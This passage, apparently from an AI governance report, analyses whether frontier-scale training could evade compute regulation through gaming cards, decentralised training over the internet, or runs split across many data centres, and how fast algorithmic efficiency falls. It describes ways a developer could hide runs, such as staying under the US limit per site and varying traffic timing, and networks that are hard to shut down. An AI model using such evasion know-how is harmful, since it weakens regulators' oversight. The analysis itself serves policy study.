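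An order that size would be hard to miss in a market this short of cards. Sales fell in the third quarter of 2026, which Peddie attributes mainly to AI demand using up the supply of memory and pushing prices beyond what many buyers would pay. *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026) repeats a report that AI companies were buying RTX 5090s by the pallet, although the photographs behind the story may be fake. Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited using these cards in data centres since 2017, but that would probably not deter someone already hiding from a government. A patient buyer could also spread the purchases over many shops and a couple of years. Prices might rise, but nobody would have to report who had the cards.

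The electricity use would be harder to hide, because the cards alone would draw about 118 megawatts, five times as much as the 32,500 H100s that could do the same run. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which together have nearly four times the peak speed of the 205,000 gaming cards. About 8,000 Rubin chips, a fifth of that site, could finish the run in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A building that housed all the gaming cards would be at least as conspicuous as that data centre and much slower at training.

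The cards would be hard to detect only if the developer spread them out. Each of 200 sites with about 1,000 cards would draw around 0.6 megawatts, which many ordinary warehouses could supply. If 205,000 homes each held one card, each card would use less power than a small electric heater, and the developer could avoid buying the cards by recruiting people who already own one.

Volunteers have never supplied anything close to the roughly 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second that the run needs for three months. Long reports that Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to medical research, briefly reached 1.2 × 10^18 in March 2020, though in higher-precision arithmetic. Long expects payment to attract far more machines, and cites Bitcoin, whose miners drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. That is about 145 times what the cards would draw, so money can bring together enough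 scattered hardware. But Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that guess at the answer to a puzzle almost independently, whereas chips training one model have to keep combining their results.

Long puts a typical internet connection at about 200 megabits per second, compared with about 500 gigabits per second between machines in a data centre. Low-communication methods let nodes exchange updates less often, but Toth and Oprisa point out that most of these methods require every node to hold and train the full model. A home with one RTX 5090 could help train a model of up to about 2 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 35 cards at every node unless the developer could also split each copy of the model between nodes over the internet. Gaming cards can therefore replace a data centre and be harder to find only if premise 4 is true.

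## Joining scattered machines into one training run

A developer who spreads a run over many sites, whether to hide it or because no single site has enough electricity, has to accept slower connections between the machines. Premise 4 is that this works at a tolerable cost. That depends heavily on the number of sites and how much hardware each has.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each node holds a full copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The nodes then average their results before starting the next batch, which keeps all copies identical. Each exchange involves one number for every weight in the model.

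Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, if the nodes had ordinary home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Sending one set of updates and receiving the average would take:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the nodes would spend about 5,000 years exchanging them.

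Breakdowns are the other problem, because every node waits for the rest and one slow or broken machine holds up the whole run. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora*, a paper on training over the internet. Meta could keep spare chips ready, but home computers drop out far more often and the organiser can't repair them.

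### Sending updates less often

The most important remedy is to let each node train alone for a while, which is called local SGD. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a version for language models. Each node starts from the same weights and processes up to 500 batches without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between its new and old weights. The nodes average these differences and apply the result to the shared model with momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This method gave much better models than simply averaging the weights.

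With 500 batches between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold and the 5,000 years become about ten. But the copies drift apart while they train separately, and more nodes make the drift worse. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 scaling study of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues implies that going from one node to eight takes about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a central one, though that is a long extrapolation from eight nodes.

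Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, reduces the time chips spend waiting for synchronisation. It divides the model into fragments and synchronises them one at a time while the chips keep training. Peak traffic falls because the nodes never send the whole model at once. The averaged weights arrive a step or more late, which does little harm if the delay is short.

Nodes can also compress what they send by rounding each number from 32 bits to eight or four, or by sending only the largest changes. Both methods discard information, so a node usually keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to its next update, a technique called error feedback. The record takes up memory, and the model may still lose some quality.

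Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used an aggressive version for *Covenant-72B*, a model with 72 billion parameters that they trained over the internet. From every block of 4,096 numbers, each node sent only the 64 largest, with two bits for each value and 12 for its position. The compression is therefore:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The nodes also trained on 30 batches between exchanges, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism. For DeepSeek-V3 on home connections, that would cut the time spent on exchanges from 5,000 years to a little over one year.

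### Splitting the model between nodes

All of these methods need a full copy of the model at each node. For DeepSeek-V3, that takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, or 335 RTX 5090s. People with one gaming card each therefore have to split the model across their machines.

In SWARM, a 2023 method, each node holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to a node with the next few. Several nodes hold copies of the same layers, so the system can send more work to the fast ones and skip any that fail. SWARM suits large models better than small ones because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data each node sends but quadruples the computing it does, so it spends less of its time waiting.

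The traffic is still heavy. In the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, one passage of 4,096 tokens produced 671 megabits of intermediate results at every handover, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Their company, Pluralis, had developed a method called Protocol Models that restricts these results to a small set of directions, so nodes can send them using about a hundredth of the data. Because this restriction is part of the model's design, it limits what developers can build. Nodes also repeat some of their calculations to save memory.

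Pluralis tested this by training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in a 40-day run that anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join. Contributors brought 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, and came and went, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The network processed 63% as much text as H100s with the same total peak speed would have in one place, and the model's prediction error stayed close to that of a centrally trained copy.

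The engineering is impressive, but outside contributors supplied little of the computing power. A snapshot of the run's public dashboard showed that Pluralis itself operated 92% of it. The whole network had the peak speed of about 29 H100s, so the contributors' share was equivalent to little more than two. Avraham and colleagues also settled on a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, over three times the upload speed that Epoch AI considers typical for a home.

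### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines because most of them only generate attempts at tasks. They send back text, which is far less data than a set of weight changes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they don't wait for the latest weights and typically use a version two to five updates old. The central machines that adjust the weights therefore have to use slightly outdated attempts, and repeating some calculations with the newer weights takes extra compute.

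Prime Intellect, a start-up, used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part and that those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

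A smaller experiment worked better. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes 14 Macs in four countries that generated attempts at answering biomedical questions by searching research papers. The model's share of correct first answers on unseen questions rose from 29% to 63%. However, a single B200 made all the weight adjustments using those attempts, and somebody else had already pretrained the model.

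The start-up Nous Research trained its model Hermes 4.3 twice, once in the ordinary way and once across 24 nodes of its Psyche network. The Psyche version scored better on a set of tests. This suggests that any harm from scattering the training was small, though one pair of runs can't establish that scattering improves a model.

As reinforcement learning makes up more of a frontier model's training, more of that training could run over slow connections. Each node still needs enough memory to run the model, which for a frontier model takes several data-centre chips.

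### The largest runs so far

This table lists joint pretraining runs in which the machines were in different places. The compute figures follow from parameters and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s from approved contributors |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | More than 1,700 consumer cards |
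| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 contributors at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 532 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 | Mostly Pluralis's own, plus 330 contributed nodes |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | A mix of home, cloud and marketplace machines |

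The figures for Pluralis's three runs come from its *What is Agora?* and its earlier account of Node0. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a run's size. Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used the least compute, because its developers stopped the run after about two days to save money. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a test of the system rather than a finished model. Another project, DiLoCoX, tested a model with 107 billion parameters, but 0G acknowledges that the connection was simulated.

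Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence for premise 4. Anyone could take part without approval, and at least 70 participants did. To guard against cheats, software tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped more on the text that participant was supposed to have used than on other text. Participants earned a cryptocurrency, TAO, for useful updates. Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models of similar size that other developers had trained in single clusters:

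| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched K2 and Llama 2 with less compute, but it also had newer and probably better data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B solved 64% of a set of school maths problems, against 79% for K2. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

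BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous people "on home internet connections". That is hard to believe, since each node had eight B200s, which Cruz estimates cost about $50 an hour to rent. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of exchange after every 20 minutes of training, with each node's downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 20 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take over ten minutes, not 70 seconds. If the limit applied to each of the eight chips, the download would take about 80 seconds, so participants probably had connections of several gigabits per second.

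The reported timings show that the chips were training 94.5% of the time. But the batch size and the length of each round imply that the B200s ran at only about a fifth of their peak speed, half the 40% that a centralised run might achieve.

Cruz criticizes Covenant-72B because hardly anyone can afford to join. Orion-100B split its model across individual A100s, so 16 of them, at about $20 an hour in total, could hold one copy. This makes joining cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of training, because the 16 A100s do less than half as much work per hour as the machines needed to join Covenant-72B, going by the two projects' reported speeds.

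A gift of compute to one open project can exceed all of this. In August 2026 Marin, which began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters that uses 23 billion of them for each token. Jensen Huang's family foundation donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems over about three months. That is nearly six times as much as Covenant-72B used, though Marin is still far from the frontier.

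### Large companies with several sites

Many of the results people cite as proof that AI training can happen outside data centres come from companies that own them. Kryś and colleagues classify GPT-4.5's training as distributed and INTELLECT-1's as decentralised.

Distributed training is already normal at the frontier. OpenAI and Google have both trained models across several data centres, though neither has published the distances. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to get at a single site. A company can divide the load between sites and connect them through unused optical fibre. Each site is still a huge building with a known owner, so dividing a run this way does very little to weaken a regulator's oversight.

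*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that divides chips into groups. The groups train independently and exchange fragments of the model through a central synchroniser, which doesn't wait for slow or broken groups. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as ordinarily trained ones, and the method needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

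They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that on average less than a minute passes between failures. The divided system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips and continue. The real experiments ran on thousands of chips, and the largest used only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than INTELLECT-1. They show that dividing the chips into eight groups need not reduce quality much at that scale, which is more encouraging than the factor of 1.5 from the earlier DiLoCo study. But similar test scores can hide a small difference in prediction error.

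This research also helps a developer who wants to hide. A Chinese company could stay below the American limit by renting just under 760 H100s at each of 43 data centres. Each site would have enough memory to train a model with 3.8 trillion parameters, so the company wouldn't need to split the model between sites. If the penalty grows as the DiLoCo study suggests, 43 sites need about twice the compute of one. A run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would then take six months instead of three and cost about $400 million instead of $192 million at the October 2026 transaction price, which a well-funded company might accept. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a run like this near that size, but it requires much less new technology than training on home computers.

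Kryś and colleagues call splitting a run this way "compute structuring". Providers could look for it by comparing how much data their customers send and to which addresses. But INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern.

Training on consumer cards requires more extra compute because it needs more sites. By the same rule, 200 warehouses with 1,000 gaming cards each would need nearly three times the compute of a central run.

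### Whether a network can gather enough compute

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralised training at frontier scale was technically feasible, but that the developers pursuing it were unlikely to gather enough compute to do it this decade.

The technical half of that judgement is based on how little INTELLECT-1 did to save bandwidth. It trained for 100 batches between exchanges of updates, which it rounded to eight bits. Epoch estimated that sending only a quarter of the numbers, at four bits each, would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. Developers usually increase the data in proportion to the model, so training it would take about 64 times the compute. Exchanging updates while training continues might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's. Epoch warned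 that many of the methods were untested in combination and that some wouldn't work.

Epoch found that compute in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch looked at Folding@home and Bitcoin to judge whether decentralised runs could keep growing. It puts Folding@home's peak at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not a frontier model of 2025. Kryś and colleagues caution that such totals don't translate directly into AI training, because Folding@home's work is so different. Bitcoin's mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI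 data centre capacity, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch inferred from these cases that decentralised networks had room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

A year later the target looks closer. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. If decentralised runs had kept growing 20-fold a year from March 2026 and frontier runs had stayed near 10^26 FLOP, decentralised runs would have caught up around the end of 2027. Even if frontier runs had grown fivefold a year, decentralised runs would have caught up in early 2030.

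But the growth seems to have stopped. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest run published since Epoch's forecast, and Pluralis's September run used about a hundredth as much compute. Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that hosted Covenant-72B, promised a trillion-parameter run for May 2026, but in August it released Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters.

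Teutonic-I didn't come from a joint run either. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants took the best model so far, trained it further on their own machines and submitted the result, which the network adopted if it predicted text measurably better. This needs almost no communication, but the compute used by participants who lose a round is wasted. The final model has an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but scored well above it on MMLU, at 75.3%, though nobody has documented whether test questions were in its training data. Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters. A copy of the successor's model card, in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, lists the weights as random, so training had not begun.

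The gap in hardware may be wider than Epoch thought. It credited Covenant's network with 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, but at that speed the run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round lengths that Lidin and colleagues report imply that it took about 80 days, at an average of 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a network would have to be about 170 times as fast. That would take about 2,900 participants with eight B200s each, at a total cost of around $350 million, before counting any efficiency lost by adding nodes.

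Covenant's method would also need redesigning for 2,900 participants, because each one downloads everyone else's update. In a single round for a 72-billion-parameter model, each participant would download nearly 6 terabytes. The obvious fix is to group the machines into fewer, larger sites, but those are easier to find.

Paying participants is a harder problem. Bitcoin miners earn a currency that many people want, whereas participants in a training network earn tokens whose value depends largely on confidence in the project. On 10 April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor, and its founder sold about $10 million worth of TAO. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers, reports that the price of TAO fell by between 20% and 28%. A network that had to pay for 23,000 B200s for three months would be very exposed to a fall like that.

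The lower frontier therefore makes Epoch's forecast less certain but does not overturn it. A rich backer could pay for the machines, but somebody with $350 million could usually rent a cluster and train more efficiently, unless providers refused to serve them. A developer who had been refused would also have to recruit thousands of strangers without attracting attention, which is close to impossible.

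Epoch's more modest conclusion is better supported. Rules that rely on finding large data centres can miss training runs below a certain size, because networks of scattered machines can carry them out without such a data centre. Judging by Covenant-72B, that size is already around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and it will rise if the networks start growing again.

### Could anyone switch it off?

Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralised run would have no obvious point of accountability or intervention. Its machines would find each other, check each other's work and replace any that failed. An authority could shut down some of them, but the others would continue. No training system was this decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025.

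The later runs haven't reached it either. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, which could have closed their accounts. In Pluralis-8B, a single server controlled which machines could join and issued them short-lived credentials, so Avraham and colleagues could remove a participant by not renewing its credentials. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they aim to do without a central organiser eventually.

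Stopping a training run is easier than shutting down the network behind it. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants restarted its three projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz. An order against the company would have interrupted the work without ending it. But the restarted training network then switched to the contest that produced Teutonic-I, so its survival doesn't show that the participants could have repeated a run like Covenant-72B on their own.

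The people who build these systems see the lack of a single controller as a safeguard. Pluralis argues that what is called open-source AI depends on rich companies giving away their models, and that outsiders can't help develop the next ones. If those companies stop, it says, a few firms will control the technology. Kryś and colleagues take the concern about concentrated power seriously, and add that people might let a model learn from private data that never leaves their machines. Public runs are also unusually easy to watch. Pluralis published its training progress and the locations of its nodes during the run, which no frontier developer does.

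However, a project can be open without using scattered machines. Marin publishes its code, data and failed experiments but trains on donated data-centre systems. Openness also doesn't make a model safe. According to its documentation, Teutonic-I has no recorded safety training and may produce harmful text.

Pluralis proposes a different approach to finished models. Each machine in its systems holds only part of the weights, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without anyone assembling the full set. Nobody could download such a model and remove its safeguards, as they can with an open-weight model. But control over its use would pass to the network, and a government that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would have to persuade or shut down enough participants to stop it running.

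## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Networks of scattered machines have completed training runs of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a Chinese company that stays under the American limit can rent enough chips abroad for almost 10^25 FLOP in a year. Runs of that size matter more as better methods let developers get more out of them. The first half of premise 5 is that the compute needed for a given ability falls fast.

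### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability. A new method that matches an old one's result with half the compute is twice as efficient. Hernandez and Brown applied this definition to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

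Language models are harder to compare because researchers rarely retrain old ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them:

prediction error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. To account for better methods, they assumed that each parameter and each token becomes worth a fixed percentage more every year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the data. They concluded that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a little under a threefold reduction each year. The estimate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other stages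 after pretraining.

Other estimates from the same period are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists this estimate alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on the falling prices of open models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability by test scores instead of prediction error. Any one test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, so they combined 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale. Each model gets a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a test where the two are equal. They then assumed that:

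capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

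The uncertainty is very large, mainly because k comes from only three generations. Estimating from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, and from Llama 3.1 alone, 20-fold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Counting only the models that used the most efficient methods at each date, which were not always the most capable, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

### What the labs' own records add

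Both studies predate the models of 2026. The best recent evidence is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI and then Anthropic published late that year. Loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives loss figures for the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record.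 Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Better methods may not be the only cause, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra imply that OpenAI's largest runs grew about 14-fold in just over a year. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep line reflects a catch-up and need not continue. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4.

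Anthropic's record is better evidence of improving methods, since most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心 reports that the unreleased model from November showed another sharp drop in loss.

Ability has not followed loss closely at Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a larger gap at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss then fell steeply in 2026 without a matching jump in indices of ability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open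 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If that holds more widely, the threefold estimate is too low for ability as a whole, because it covers only pretraining.

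Converting the two loss records into a yearly rate of efficiency gain would require knowing how much compute each model took, but the records do make a slowdown in 2026 unlikely. A reasonable central guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, and a cautious guess is threefold.

### From 10^26 FLOP to 10^24

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 has some worrying ability. A developer could reproduce the ability with 10^24 FLOP once methods had become 100 times as efficient. The wait, in years, is:

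ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a hundredfold drop takes 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it takes 2.6 years. At the fast end of the range that Ho and colleagues gave in 2025, it would take about 14 months, and at the slow end it would never happen.

Hardware also gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) also reports that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, which is 1.4-fold a year. The gains from hardware and methods multiply, so the cost of a given ability would fall 4.2-fold a year if methods improve threefold a year, and 8.5-fold if they improve sixfold. This table starts from $192 million, the cost of renting H100s for 10^26 FLOP at the October 2026 transaction price.

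| Yearly gain from better methods | 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^24 | $192 million falls to $1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Sixfold | Mid-2029 | Early 2029 |
| Ninefold | Early 2029 | Late 2028 |

The dates in the last column assume that chips get cheaper to rent as well as to make, although H100 rents rose in 2026.

A run of 10^24 FLOP is much easier to hide than one of 10^26. It takes 325 H100s or roughly 2,050 RTX 5090s for 90 days, and is only about twice the size of the Covenant-72B run. A company that keeps just under 760 H100s busy for a year, the most that the American rule allows without a licence, would need the compute requirement to fall only about tenfold rather than 100-fold. That takes 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

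### Improvements that need scale

These dates assume that a better method helps a small run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They undid the main improvements of the past decade in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Together, the improvements had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76. The trend in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

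Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain appears only in larger runs. They trained LSTMs, the standard design until about 2017, and Transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high prediction error, and only a 29th to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. If those curves continue to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, the Transformer is about 350 times as efficient at that scale. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplies the gain by 3.7. The smaller improvements bring the total to a factor of about 3,400.

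They extrapolate a long way, since the largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters. They also didn't test reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023. Even so, their results are a good reason not to apply one yearly rate to everyone. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that ten years of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that hardware would have contributed under Moore's law.

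But a run of 10^16 FLOP is tiny, and one H100 could finish it in about 25 seconds. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can already use the improvements Gundlach and colleagues studied, because that is well above the scale at which they find a gain in the thousands. It is less certain that such a developer could use future improvements. If the leading labs find methods that work well at 10^26 FLOP and poorly at 10^24, their models will improve quickly while the compute needed to copy them falls slowly.

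Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a lab's own figures could hide the effect of scale on these gains. To measure how much its methods have improved, a lab will probably ask how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In Davidson's made-up example, this year's model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about threefold. But this year's model also used three times as much compute as last year's. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5.

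Davidson considers that bias small, because a lab's runs grow only modestly between measurements. It would be larger for a developer working at a hundredth of the lab's scale. If a small developer's efficiency doubles only half as often as the lab's, its yearly gain is about 2.4-fold instead of sixfold, and a 100-fold reduction in compute takes 5.1 years instead of 2.6.

Small developers are also less likely to discover methods that help only in large training runs. Such a method can look useless in a small experiment, and a developer without a large cluster has no way to test it at scale.

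### Improvements that stay secret

A small developer can use a better method only after someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers it, and the leading labs publish less than they know. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki wrote that releasing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

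Secrecy delays the spread of an ability but may not slow it afterwards. If every improvement reaches outsiders a year late, the dates in the table become a year later, but the compute that outsiders need still falls just as fast. Secrets may also come out all at once. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses what would happen if labs agreed to cap how well their models predict text but kept improving their methods. The labs would build up a stock of unused methods, which others could get through theft or a leak.

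### What small budgets have bought

The costs of reproducing older models give a rough check on these rates. The figures for the image classifier and GPT-3 come from Pilz and colleagues, and those for GPT-2 come from Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI.

| Model reproduced | Original cost | Later cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
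| GPT-3 | At least $4.6 million (2020) | About a tenth of that (2022) | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2 | About $43,000 (2019) | About $73 (2026) | 2.5-fold |

Karpathy's model trained in about three hours on eight H100s, which is roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It scored slightly above GPT-2's 0.257 on CORE, an average over 22 language tests.

All of these costs include the effect of cheaper hardware, yet none fell as fast as 4.2-fold a year, the rate expected if methods improved threefold a year and chips also got cheaper. The cost for GPT-2, which has the longest record, fell most slowly, as one would expect if small runs gain less than large ones. This is weak evidence, because rental prices are a crude measure of hardware and the GPT-3 figure was a company's claim about its own service.

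Speed records look more impressive, but part of the improvement comes from keeping the chips busier, which reduces the training time and not the number of operations. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes to under three by late 2025, which lowered the cost from about $16 to $1 at the October 2026 transaction price. Progress has come in bursts, and a trick that works on a model this small may not help one a thousand times larger.

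DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a capable model trained with relatively little compute. It took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In DeepSeek's tests, its pretrained version scored 87.1% on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. The largest Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, scored 84.4% with more than ten times the compute. Five months of general progress can't explain a gap that wide, so some developers are much more efficient than others at any given time.

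DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million and said in its technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the number as the cost of building such a model. In 2025 DeepSeek gave a figure of $294,000 for its reasoning model R1, but this covered only the reinforcement learning and other later training that turned V3 into R1. Including V3's final training run raises the cost of R1 to about $5.9 million, 20 times the published figure, and that total still excludes failed experiments.

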